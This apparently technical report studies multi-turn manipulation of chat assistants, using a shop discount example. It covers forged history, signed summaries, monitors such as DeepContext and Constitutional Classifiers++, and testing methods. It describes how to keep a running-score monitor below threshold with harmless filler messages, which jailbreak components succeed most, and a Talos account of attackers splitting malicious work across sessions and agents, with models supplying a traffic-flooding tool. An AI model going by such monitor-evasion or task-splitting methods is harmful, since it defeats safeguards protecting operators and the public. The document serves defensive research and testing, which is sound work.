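### Signed summaries and temporary threads

An application that summarizes its history to shorten it has to decide who writes the summary. If the client writes it, a dishonest client can add a promise the assistant never made. Since September 14, 2026, Anthropic has offered a beta feature in which its server writes and signs the summary.

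According to *Compaction*, Amazon's guide to using the feature on AWS, the client sends the messages it wants to condense, and the model summarizes them in a separate call. The server returns a signed summary, which the client puts in place of the old messages in later requests. If the client has altered the summary, the server rejects the request. The server keeps no record between requests, so the client still holds the history.

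The signature shows that the server wrote the summary, but not that the summarized conversation took place. Amazon's example includes an unsigned assistant message in plain text. A client could apparently put an invented promise in such a message, have the server summarize it, and receive a validly signed summary of a false conversation. To prevent this, the server would have to verify the messages before summarizing them.

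Developers can supply their own instructions for the summary. A classifier screens these first, and if it is unavailable, the server returns an error instead of skipping the check. This may stop some attempts to misuse the summarizer, but Amazon describes screening only the developer's instructions, not the conversation itself.

An older version of the feature automatically summarizes the history once it reaches a set length, 150,000 tokens by default. Its standard instructions cover progress, next steps and lessons learned, but don't mention rules. Summaries often lose restrictions, so a developer should either explicitly instruct the model to include them or, better, pin them outside the summary.

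Summarizing a long history can soon save money. In one of Amazon's examples, the model reads 180,000 tokens and writes a 3,500-token summary. At Claude Opus 5.5's listed price of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, that costs about $0.79. Sending the full history again would cost $0.72 each turn, while sending the summary would cost about a cent, so the savings exceed the cost of summarizing after two turns. Discounts for text that the provider has cached would delay that point.

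OpenAI's version returns an encrypted item. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes a separate compaction service as fully stateless, since the client sends the full history and receives a shorter one to use in its next request. This suits customers who don't want OpenAI to retain their data. However, OpenAI describes the item as opaque and not meant for people to interpret, so the shop can't check whether the refund rule survived. Anthropic's signed summary is ordinary text, which a developer can read but can't change.

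OpenAI also lets developers either send the growing history themselves or send only the new message with a reference to the previous response. A team that switches to the second option no longer sends the assistant's earlier turns, but this protects the shop only if visitors can't choose which response the reference points to. Developers who follow Google's advice to store the messages themselves are also responsible for protecting them.

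Anthropic's server-held option, called message threads, has been in beta since November 2, 2026. The server keeps the conversation, and each later request contains only the new messages. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. Anthropic presents threads as a way to send smaller requests and get faster responses, and doesn't mention forged history.

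The short lifetime is good for privacy, but it makes threads less useful for security. If the shop's customer goes to find her order number and returns after six minutes, the application has to supply the earlier turns from its own copy. If that copy is in her browser, she can change it before the application sends it back. The shop therefore needs its own secure record even if it uses threads.

### What dropping the history buys

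With memoryless handling, there are no earlier turns to forge, store or sign. In *Automating Deception*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) provide some evidence on how much this helps against gradual escalation. They used GPT-5 to write 1,500 five-turn attacks based on the foot-in-the-door technique, 1,000 about illegal activities and 500 about offensive content. They tested seven models on these attacks, once with the whole conversation and once with only the final message.

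These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | Illegal activities, with history | Illegal activities, without | Offensive content, with history | Offensive content, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 33.5% | 0.7% | 97.4% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5 | 43.9% | 28.9% | 84.6% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 59.4% | 27.4% | 66.0% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 14.4% | 11.8% | 80.8% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 24.1% | 11.6% | 68.2% | 78.8% |
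| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.7% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Averaged over the five OpenAI models, dropping the history cut the success rate for illegal activities from 35% to 16%, but the rate for offensive content fell only from 79% to 78%. On GPT-4o and GPT-5 Mini, offensive requests succeeded more often without the history.

Conversation history can also help the defender. In early tests, Kumarappan and Mujoo found that mentioning the sensitive subject more often led to more refusals, possibly because the repetition made the danger easier to recognize. A model that receives only the last message misses the earlier mentions.

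Many attacks may have still worked without the earlier turns because the final message kept its excuse in both versions. In the attacks about illegal activities, the user claims a professional reason for asking and repeats it at the end. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the earlier turns, not of the excuse. In the offensive conversations, the user mostly expressed confusion in the earlier turns, so removing them took away little that could have persuaded the model.

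The attacks also followed fixed scripts. An attacker who adapts to the model's replies might gain more from the history, so the experiment may underestimate how much dropping it helps. But an attacker who knows that the application drops the history can put the whole conversation into one message, which worked about as well as a real conversation in Ha and colleagues' tests.

An automated judge scored the replies, and in a check it agreed with people 98% of the time. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the direction of the results is more useful than the exact rates.

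Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest a compromise they call pretext stripping, in which the safety system checks the last message again without the history, while the model can still use the earlier turns to answer. This might catch a request that is plainly harmful on its own, but it wouldn't remove an excuse repeated in that message. It would also miss a harmful request whose meaning depends on earlier turns, such as "Then do that, please", so it can't replace a check of the whole conversation.

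Without history, the average attack success rate on the OpenAI models fell from about 57% to 47%, with the two kinds of request weighted equally. The experiment didn't measure the harm to honest users. Suppose, hypothetically, that the shop has 10,000 chats a month, 4,000 of which need at least one follow-up, plus another 100 that are attacks like these. Dropping the history would stop about ten attacks but make 4,000 customers repeat themselves. That would be a bad choice for most support services, but it may be reasonable for a translation box, whose users rarely refer to an earlier message.

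Keeping only part of the history is often more practical. The shop's application could store the order number, the delivery status and the address the customer chose, and pass these to the model with the last few turns. The status would come from the database and the address from the customer's account, so an old assistant reply couldn't change either. The customer could still answer a recent offer with "Then do that, please."

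The server can also remove selected parts of the transcript. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes clearing old tool results before the transcript reaches the model. This could remove a web page containing a malicious instruction, but anything the model had already written because of that page would remain.

### The five designs against the four attacks

The table assumes that each design works as intended. "Imitation" means an invented dialogue that a user types into an ordinary message.

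| Design | Fabricated history | Context flooding | Gradual escalation | Planted persistent memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client-held history | No protection | No protection beyond size limits | No protection | No protection |
| Client-held history with signatures | Stops replaced turns, but not imitation | Stops floods of forged turns, but not long user messages or documents | No protection; rollback also works unless the server remembers the latest tag | No protection |
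| Server-held history | Stops replaced turns if clients can't write assistant messages, but not imitation | Stops floods of forged turns, but not long user messages or documents | No protection, but keeps a full record for review | No protection |
| Shortened or summarized history | Depends on who writes the summary and whether its source was genuine | Limits the total text, but may remove the rules | May remove earlier steps, or preserve a false conclusion without showing how it arose | No protection; a summary can repeat the false note |
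| Memoryless handling | Stops replaced turns, but not imitation | Prevents buildup over several turns, but not one long message | Stops attacks that need earlier replies, but the last message may work alone | Helps only if the application also stops loading stored notes |

An operator can combine these designs. The shop could reasonably hold the history on its own server, send the model only the recent turns and the pinned rules, and keep the full chat in a log that customers can't edit. If the shop has to store chats in the browser, it should sign them and check the last tag for rollbacks. It should also set a date for deleting the log, late enough to investigate a disputed refund but no later than necessary.

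## Training and monitoring on whole conversations

A full chat log helps against gradual escalation only if a person or program reads the messages together, and soon enough to act. A filter that scores messages one at a time would probably pass all five in the shop's discount conversation.

### A running score

Suppose a filter rates each message from 0 (harmless) to 1 (plainly forbidden) and blocks anything above 0.7. An attacker sends five messages that each rate 0.3, and all five get through. A conversation monitor could instead keep a running score, which retains 90% of its previous value and adds the rating of the new message:

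sₙ = 0.9 · sₙ₋₁ + rₙ

| Message | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating (r) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Running score (s) | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 1.03 | 1.23 |

If the monitor raises an alert when the running score passes 1, it does so on the fourth message.

The same rule also flags innocent users. Suppose a nurse asks a medical chatbot a long series of questions about overdoses, each rated only 0.15. Her score passes 1 on the eleventh question. When every message has the same rating, the score climbs toward ten times that rating, so any rating above 0.1 triggers an alert if the conversation lasts long enough. Retaining 50% of the score instead of 90% would keep the nurse's score below 0.3, but it would also keep the attacker's below 0.6, so neither would trigger an alert.

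An attacker who knows the rule can also keep the score below 0.88, however long the conversation lasts, by sending three messages rated 0 after each suspicious one.

Researchers have trained monitors on example conversations because a fixed sum can't distinguish five messages that build on one another from five that only share a sensitive subject.

### Two monitors that learn from sequences

Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, replace the fixed 90% with an amount that a neural network sets for each message. An encoder first turns the user's message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The network then updates its state, a list of 2,048 numbers that stands for the conversation so far:

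hₜ = (1 − zₜ) · hₜ₋₁ + zₜ · cₜ

Here hₜ₋₁ is the old state, cₜ is a candidate for the new state, and each value in zₜ lies between 0 and 1. When zₜ is close to 0, the network keeps most of the old state, so a few harmless messages needn't erase an earlier warning. A final classifier receives both the state and the latest message, so an openly forbidden request can trigger an alert by itself.

The encoder reads only the user's messages. In the shop example, the 30% figure first appears in the assistant's reply, so this monitor would have to detect the attack from the customer's messages alone.

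The researchers trained a filter called DeepContext on 437,058 conversations, about a fifth of them malicious, and tested it on 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 harmless conversations. It caught 83% of the attacks, after 4.24 turns on average, and added 19 milliseconds of delay per turn. They report that 86% of its alerts were correct, which implies false alarms on about 3.5% of the harmless conversations. The best of the nine other filters they tested caught 61% of the attacks, and Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught 11%.

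Giving an ordinary safety model the whole conversation didn't help. Of four language models used as filters, three did better with only the last five turns than with the full text, and the fourth did equally well with either. Albrethsen and colleagues think harmless text dilutes the signs of an attack.

The test probably overstates DeepContext's performance. DeepContext's developers, who work at the security company Highflame, ran the test themselves. The attacks were also longer than the harmless conversations, with a median of seven turns compared with four, so a monitor could have improved its score just by counting turns.

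In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (July 2026) described a serious case of that problem. In one public dataset, every gradual attack had three user turns and every comparison conversation had one, so counting turns separated them perfectly. For their own tests, they generated 600 eight-turn attacks and paired each with a harmless conversation of the same length on the same subject.

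The Conversational Risk Accumulation framework tracks three signals: how far the conversation has moved from its opening subject, how much sensitive information the replies have disclosed about each person or organization, and whether refusals have become rarer over the past six turns. The system keeps the disclosed information in a graph that grows from turn to turn.

None of the three would clearly pick out the shop's discount conversation, which stays on one subject, discloses nothing sensitive and contains no refusals. A shop would have to add its own signal, such as a discount figure above the assistant's limit.

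A weighted sum of the signals barely distinguished attacks from harmless conversations. Its AUROC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless conversation, was 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. When set to catch 90% of attacks, it also flagged two thirds of the harmless twins.

Mishra and colleagues then trained a small network on the signals and five simpler measurements, such as the length of each reply. It scored 0.993. When they had another model reword the stock sentences in the conversations and repeated the experiment, the score fell to 0.829, which suggests that the network had partly learned those sentences. A second version, trained to ignore the type of attack, scored 0.919 both times. At the 90% setting, this version flagged 29% of the harmless twins in the original test and 17.5% in the reworded one.

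New types of attack remained difficult. Using a larger set with five types, the researchers trained the second version on four and tested it on the fifth. It scored 0.647 on average, but 0.26 on requests that the attacker had split into fragments, which is much worse than guessing.

Its results on ordinary chats depended heavily on the threshold. At 0.476, chosen to catch 90% of attacks, the second version flagged all 1,000 ordinary chats. At 0.492, it flagged none and, according to the paper, caught every test attack. Raising the threshold can't catch more attacks on the same test set, so the 90% is probably a target, not a measured result. The researchers also chose the higher threshold using the same 1,000 chats, so a fresh sample might well produce false alarms. Elsewhere, the paper's text reports no false alarms for one setting, but the table beside it gives a false alarm rate of 60%.

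The most realistic test used 750 attacks written by people. With a threshold fixed in advance, the first version of the network caught only 20.7% of them and flagged 1.8% of harmless chats.

On the original eight-turn test, the second version raised alerts with an average of 3.65 turns left, around the middle of the conversation. Calculating the signals took 73 milliseconds per turn in an eight-turn conversation but 1.7 seconds at 128 turns, because the software recalculates them from the beginning each time. DeepContext avoids this by updating a fixed-size state.

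Neither paper reports results against attackers who adapt to the monitor. Albrethsen and colleagues used attacks from existing collections. Mishra and colleagues describe three fixed ways of disguising an attack, including inserting harmless turns between the attacker's messages, but don't report results for them.

The two papers also report different results for the rival filter Qwen3Guard. A large version caught 36% of the attacks in DeepContext's test, while a much smaller one ranked the human-written attacks in the other study almost perfectly. A buyer should therefore test any monitor on the service's own conversations before trusting a published rate.

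### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is hostile, and that a monitor flags 90% of hostile conversations and 1% of harmless ones. In a million conversations, it would flag 90 of the 100 hostile ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 10,089 alerts, or about 0.9%, would be correct.

In DeepContext's test, 86% of alerts were correct, but attacks made up 21% of the conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 were hostile, only about one alert in 400 would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

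A larger share of alerts are correct when attacks are more common. In the earlier example, the shop had 100 attacks and 10,000 ordinary chats a month. The monitor with 90% detection and 1% false alarms would raise 190 alerts, 90 of them correct, and an employee could read them all. An operator therefore needs a rough estimate of how often attacks occur before deciding what an alert should do.

A second check can help even when attacks are rare. If a second monitor with the same error rates examined the 10,089 flagged conversations, and its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's, 81 hostile and about 100 harmless conversations would remain flagged, so nearly half the alerts would be correct. Real monitors often make the same mistakes, though, and both would probably flag the nurse's questions about overdoses.

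### How Anthropic screens whole exchanges

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system at Anthropic that screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its predecessor used one classifier for the user's input and another that checked only the model's output. Attackers got past the input classifier by scattering pieces of a request through a long text. They got past the output classifier by having the model replace dangerous terms with harmless ones, so that the output made sense only to someone who had read the input.

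Anthropic replaced the pair with a classifier that reads the reply together with the conversation leading up to it. Paid testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the old system and two in 226,000 against the new one, about half the rate. Two weaknesses are too few to settle whether the new system is better. If it were no better, testers would be expected to find about four in 226,000 queries, and they would find two or fewer by chance about one time in five.

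The new classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair, so Anthropic added a lightweight first stage. A probe reads the protected model's internal activity while the model writes and sends suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier. The final score combines both results. The probe is more useful in this combination than a second separate classifier would be, because its errors overlapped less with the first classifier's.

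Training such a probe is difficult because the label applies to the whole exchange. If two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph toward 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight to the points where the probe was most confident of harm, so the harmless opening hardly counted. They also averaged the score over neighboring tokens, a short-range version of the running score, so that one odd word wouldn't trigger an alert.

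In a December 2025 trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of queries, or 500 in a million. If one query in 10,000 were hostile, at most 100 of those 500 flags could be correct, and the rest would be false alarms. Anthropic doesn't report the actual number of false alarms.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one serious weakness. They could change their approach after each failure, so this is better evidence about adaptive attackers than there is for either of the other monitors. However, Cunningham and colleagues don't report results for gradual escalation separately. Experts outside the paid program had also found attacks on an earlier two-stage version that worked across all the test questions, though this took a lot of effort and automated tools.

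The system protects against one narrow group of dangers and uses the model's internal activity, which the shop can't read. The shop could still copy the two-stage design, with a check that needs little compute on every chat and a stronger model for the few that look suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues report that OpenAI also uses two stages, starting with a fast filter for high-risk subjects such as biology.

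### What an alert should do

Since many alerts will be false, the first response should barely inconvenience an innocent user. Mishra and colleagues recommend starting with a warning and a question about what the user wants to do. If the risk persists, the application can ask for confirmation or another login, then switch to stricter instructions or a more cautious model, and finally end the conversation. They didn't measure how well these steps work.

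After a first alert, the shop could have a stronger model review the chat more closely, which the customer wouldn't notice. If the chat still looked suspicious, the assistant could stop suggesting discount figures or drafting messages from managers. It would still help with orders and deliveries, so an honest customer could track her parcel.

Starting a fresh session removes the 30% example the customer could otherwise point to. The application could carry over her order number and the delivery status from the database, and leave out everything the assistant had written about discounts. It also has to carry over the monitor's score, or the new session would reset it for an attacker. An honest customer would have to explain her problem again, so restarting the session needs better evidence than a single alert.

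### Training the model to resist

Developers can also train the model itself on multi-turn attacks. They collect conversations in which an attack succeeded, write a better reply for the turn where the model should have changed course, and train the model to prefer it. In the shop's case, that would be turn 2, where the assistant first named the 30%. The training set also needs harmless conversations with similar openings. Otherwise the model can do well in training by refusing every request on the subject, including the nurse's questions.

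Albrethsen and colleagues cite one such method, MTSA, which uses reinforcement learning. They argue that such training can't replace a monitor, because it happens before the model is in use and can't intervene when someone invents a new attack. Mishra and colleagues' network did poorly on unfamiliar attack types, which is a reason to also test a trained model on types left out of its training.

Another approach trains the model to respect the chain of command among roles. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to rank system messages first, followed by developers, users and tool results. They define the ranking with sets. Starting with all possible replies, the model considers each source in order:

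Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply remains; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Bᵢ₋₁ contains the replies that satisfy the higher-ranked sources, and Cᵢ contains those that satisfy the next source. Suppose the shop limits discounts to 10%. If a customer asks for an answer in French, some replies satisfy both the limit and her request, so the model answers in French. If she demands a 30% discount, no reply can satisfy both, so the model ignores her demand.

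The training tasks were easy, such as never revealing a PIN or always including a certain word, so that a failure would show that the model had ranked its instructions wrongly rather than that it lacked ability. An attacker model tried out messages on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them until it ran out of attempts. A short program then checked whether the reply obeyed the higher-ranked instruction. Some tasks contained harmless requests that only looked forbidden, such as one for a password that the instructions described as not confidential. Refusing these counted as a failure.

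| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the higher-ranked instruction, average of 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Same, against people who adapted their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Unsafe behavior with a safety policy in the system message | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Harmless lookalike requests handled correctly, similar to training | 79% | 100% |
| Harmless lookalike requests handled correctly, outside test | 91% | 90% |
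| Chat replies preferred to those of an older model, o1 | 71% | 66% |

The training didn't noticeably increase needless refusals. They disappeared on tasks like those in the training, and the score on an outside test fell by one point. But the trained model did worse in ordinary chat, where it won fewer comparisons with o1 and scored lower on a measure of what users like.

These results cover only part of the multi-turn problem, since each training task put the attack in a single lower-ranked message. The ranking also doesn't include the assistant's own earlier replies, so it doesn't determine how much weight a forged offer should carry. It doesn't help in the early turns of a gradual attack either, when the customer's questions don't conflict with any rule. It should help at the end, when the customer asks for a 30% code, which plainly conflicts with a 10% limit. A model trained well with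 Guo and colleagues' method should refuse that request whatever came before, provided the rule is still in the transcript.

### Attacks spread over several conversations

A monitor that sees one conversation at a time misses an attack spread over several. In August 2026, Talos, Cisco's security research group, published an analysis of prompt logs recovered from the computers of attackers who had used AI coding assistants. Some attackers split risky work across sessions and files so that no single session revealed the work's purpose. Others claimed to own the systems they were targeting, and the models often accepted this without proof.

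Mascellino (2026), in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, describes an extreme case, an attack toolkit called Hephaestus. Its operators divided the work among more than a dozen AI agents, none of which had the full objective. Mascellino also reports that a fraud operator stored an instruction for the model to treat every target as approved in advance, and that this instruction influenced each new session.

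The logs come from attackers who left them behind, so they show that splitting tasks can work, but not how often it does. One model in the logs supplied a basic version of a tool for overloading websites with traffic before it objected, which shows why detection has to come early.

Linking an account's sessions would reveal some of the pattern that is lost when an attack is split across conversations. If an attacker puts each of the five messages rated 0.3 in a separate conversation, no conversation's running score rises above 0.3, while a score kept for the whole account reaches 1.23. But the nurse's score would also carry over from one week to the next, so people whose jobs involve sensitive subjects would trigger more false alarms.

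Account-level review also intrudes much more on users' privacy, because the provider has to link conversations to a person and keep something from each one. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of a million accounts, each with 30 conversations. If reviewers open the full history of every flagged account, they gain access to 300,000 innocent conversations, which may include people's health, money or family problems, compared with 10,000 if they check one conversation per flagged account.

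Albrethsen and colleagues suggest tracking the monitor's numerical state instead of having people read large text logs. This would reduce routine reading, but the numbers still come from private messages, and a reviewer can't tell whether an alert is correct without reading some of the text. A provider can limit the intrusion by reserving account-level scores for the most serious dangers, deleting them after a fixed time, and requiring a second automated check before anyone opens a conversation.

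Even then, an attacker can use several accounts or switch to another model. Talos watched one attacker leave a restricted model for an unrestricted one, which completed the task.

The shop can handle its own version of this problem without reading any chats. Its payment software can count the discounts and refunds issued to each account and block any more once the account reaches a limit, whether the customer got them in one conversation or several.

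## Testing a chat system against multi-turn manipulation

The shop can check the limit in its payment software by trying to exceed it. Its other defenses depend on how a model reacts to a conversation, and the same conversation can end differently each time, so the shop has to run many conversations and count the failures. Before the first run, it should decide which outcomes are forbidden and what access and budgets the attackers get, because a tester who chooses these after seeing the results can make almost any system look safe or unsafe.

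### Deciding what to test

A forbidden outcome has to be specific enough to check. For example, a tester can use the payment log, without a judge, to check whether "the assistant issues a discount code above 10% without a manager's approval." The tester should also record when the assistant promises something that the payment software then blocks, because the shop needs to know how often it relies on that software to catch the model's failures.

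Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that an attack success rate (ASR) can be interpreted only alongside the criteria for success, the range of requests and the conditions of the attack. Comparing two ASRs that differ in these is like comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another, and a larger sample doesn't fix the mismatch.

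The tester then chooses which attacker to play and uses only the access that attacker would have. A tester playing a website visitor should type into the website's message box instead of calling the API, and one playing a document's author should supply only the document.

Every attack gets the same limits on turns, retries, restarts and total messages, and a written stopping rule. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a conversation ends when the judges' consensus condition for a jailbreak is met, when the attacking model refuses twice in a row to write a message, or after ten rounds. The test logs the attacking model's refusals, because a low ASR might otherwise mean only that it wouldn't attack.

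### Five attacks on equal terms

*MT-JailBench*, published in May 2026, shows how much budgets and judges can change a result. It rebuilds five known attacks from interchangeable modules: a judge, an overall strategy, a generator that writes the next message, a refinement step that rewrites a failed message, and a flow controller that decides whether to continue, retry, restart or stop.

The researchers ran the attacks on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, with at most five turns per conversation. In the generous setting, each attack kept its original design and could send up to 50 messages. In the limited setting, it could send ten and couldn't restart. They also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter rule, under which three judges had to agree. These are the success rates on GPT-5:

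| Attack | Generous budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Generous budget, three judges | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Crescendo rose from last place to second, and Foot-in-the-Door fell from second place to last. On the other three models, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3, Crescendo came first under the strictest conditions. The smaller budget most hurt attacks that restart or backtrack. Most of Foot-in-the-Door's score came from its own judge.

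The lowest figures may be inaccurate. All three judges were GPT-4o with different instructions, so they could share mistakes. An attack that stops once its own lenient judge rates it a success may also have stopped too early to meet the other two judges' criteria.

To find out which modules mattered, the researchers swapped parts from the other attacks into Crescendo and tested each version on GPT-4o. The message generator made the largest difference, while refinement and flow control had moderate effects. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks, generate each message in response to the model's last reply, whereas the other three plan their messages in advance. A tester who only replays fixed scripts may therefore underestimate the risk.

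However, a tester may not need many strategies. With the other modules held fixed, repeating Crescendo's single strategy eventually succeeded about as often as using X-Teaming's generator, which used a different strategy each time.

Combining Crescendo's generator with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control produced an attack that beat both originals on 19 of 21 models. The exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, where plain Crescendo did better. On Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o, the combined attack succeeded 79–86% of the time against three defenses, including one that follows the whole conversation. In the main comparison, without defenses, it succeeded 89% of the time on Llama-3-70B and 84% on GPT-4o.

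### Changing only the history

An adaptive attack measures what an attacker can achieve but doesn't isolate the effect of the conversation history. To do that, the tester keeps the wording of the final request fixed and changes only what comes before it. The request has to make sense on its own, as "Please issue a 30% discount code for my order" does.

| Condition | What comes before the final request | What a higher ASR than with no history suggests |
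|---|---|---|
| No history | Only the system instructions | This is the baseline |
| Genuine | Four turns in which the assistant writes its own replies | The conversation makes the model more willing |
| Forged | Four turns with assistant replies written by the tester | The application accepts invented turns and the model acts on them |
| Long filler | Harmless text | Length weakens the rules or pushes them out |
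| Planted memory | A false note saved in an earlier session | The system stores the note, retrieves it and acts on it |

A full test would put perhaps 100 different requests through every condition, each in a fresh session.

If the assistant refuses early in the genuine condition, the tester should still send the final request and count the conversation. Dropping such conversations would leave only those that were going well for the attacker.

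The forged condition needs two versions. In the first, the forged turns copy a genuine conversation exactly. If the application accepts them, the model receives the same text as in the genuine conversation, so this version tests the application's checks. In the second, the forged turns include replies the assistant would be unlikely to write, which tests what an attacker gains from inventing replies.

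In one run, the filler should be as long as the genuine turns, about 1,600 tokens for the shop, and in another it should approach the application's 7,000-token limit. The tester also has to check whether the discount rule was still in the transcript. For planted memory, the tester should log separately whether the system stored the note, retrieved it and acted on it.

*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) adds a useful condition in which the attacker repeats the forbidden request with minor rewording. On GPT-4o, the direct request succeeded 12% of the time, repetition 18% and gradual escalation 71%. The figures for Llama-3.3-70B were 5%, 9% and 44%. This suggests the content of the earlier turns matters more than their number. The size of the gap may depend on the judge, because the escalation was in the style of Foot-in-the-Door, the attack whose success rate fell most under stricter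 judging in *MT-JailBench*.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues kept the number of turns fixed and changed the order of the earlier questions. On Llama-3, steadily more harmful questions succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 46% for repeated mild questions and 48% for a random order. But on two Vicuna models, repeated mild questions succeeded exactly as often as steadily more harmful ones.

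When a long attack succeeds, the tester can also shorten it. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) keeps the attacker's messages unchanged and removes earlier history to measure how much of that history the attack needed.

### Harmless controls

Testers should also run every history with a permitted final request, such as one for a 10% discount code. Suppose the assistant refuses 75 of 100 forbidden requests after the genuine turns, but also 40 of 100 permitted ones. It has become more likely to refuse any request on the subject, and many honest customers would not get a discount they were entitled to.

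The controls should include awkward but honest conversations, such as one with a customer who really has had two late parcels and asks whether the shop makes exceptions. Simple order-tracking requests are not enough, because even an overcautious system would refuse few of them.

### Working out the true rate

Suppose 8 of 100 forbidden requests succeed with no history and 25 of 100 after genuine turns. These are samples, so the underlying rates could be higher or lower. A standard 95% interval for an observed rate p in n independent conversations is

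(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The 95% confidence interval runs from 17.5% to 34.3% for 25 successes and from 4.1% to 15.0% for 8. Over many repeated tests, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

That calculation assumes a judge that makes no mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It uses the judge's sensitivity, the share of real successes it catches, and its specificity, the share of real failures it clears:

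corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, an observed rate of 25% becomes 0.20/0.85, or 23.5%. An observed rate of 8% becomes 0.03/0.85, or 3.5%, less than half the observed rate.

The judge's errors distort low rates most because nearly all the conversations are failures, and the judge can mistake any of them for a success. At a true rate of 3.5%, it would count about three real successes and five failures as successes per 100 conversations, so most of the eight would be mistakes. At 23.5%, it would count about 21 real successes and four failures as successes, and the two real successes it missed would partly cancel the false alarms. This judge overstates any true rate below one third and understates any rate above it.

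*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the same correction to a judge that decided whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The correction changed raw rates of about 5–8% the most, and changed rates near 20% by less than a percentage point.

The tester has to estimate the judge's accuracy from replies that people have also labeled, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate θ as

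[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labeled failures and successes. When θ is small, the term for failures is larger than the term for successes, so people should label more failures than successes.

Suppose people label 100 failures and 100 successes, and the judge classifies 95 of the failures and 90 of the successes correctly. With Lee and colleagues' adjustments for small samples, the interval around 23.5% runs from about 13% to 35%, and the interval around 3.5% runs from zero to about 13%.

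A weak judge makes this much worse, because the correction divides by a small number, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns. If sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, the divisor is 0.2, and a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a five-point error in the corrected rate.

A judge may report no successful attacks because it can't detect them. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied judges of agents that handle transactions, argues that a 0% success rate from a judge that misses attacks can't set an upper limit on the true rate without independent human labels. People therefore need to read some of the replies that the judge cleared.

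The tester should also check the judge separately in each condition, since it may make more mistakes on long conversations. If it correctly clears only 90% of non-failures after genuine turns, the observed rate of 25% drops to about 19% after correction. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected two conditions separately, and the difference between them shrank from 11.3 to 3.2 points. But with only 48 calibration examples per condition, the interval ran from −14.6 to 19.7 points, too wide to show which condition had the higher rate.

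### What to report

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey drawing on 373 studies, lists the details a reader needs to interpret a multi-turn test. The table combines that list with the survey's general requirements for safety tests and fills in each item for the shop.

| Detail | Example for the shop |
|---|---|
| Maximum turns | Five |
| Retries and stopping rule | Three retries per turn, no restarts, stop at the first success |
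| State between trials | New session each time, with memory cleared |
| Hidden signals the attacker can observe | None; the attacker receives only the replies |
| What counts as success | One code above 10%, or completion of a longer forbidden task |
| Judge | The payment log for codes; a model checked against human labels for promises |
| System tested | Date, model version, system instructions, settings and tools |
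| Cost to honest users | Share of permitted requests refused |

Ulurmak and Kurban also recommend choosing several attempt budgets in advance, such as one, five and ten attempts, and reporting the result at each. Such figures are rare. In their audit of ten models, public sources directly reported robustness to 100 attempts for only two.

### Mistakes that spoil a test

If trials share a session, an account or a memory, one attack can help the next, and the ASR may rise as the test goes on. The tester can check for this by mentioning an invented word in one trial and asking about it in the next. Carryover between trials can also make the system look safer, for instance if a monitor has flagged the test account and tightened its limits. Running the conditions in random order helps spread these effects across them.

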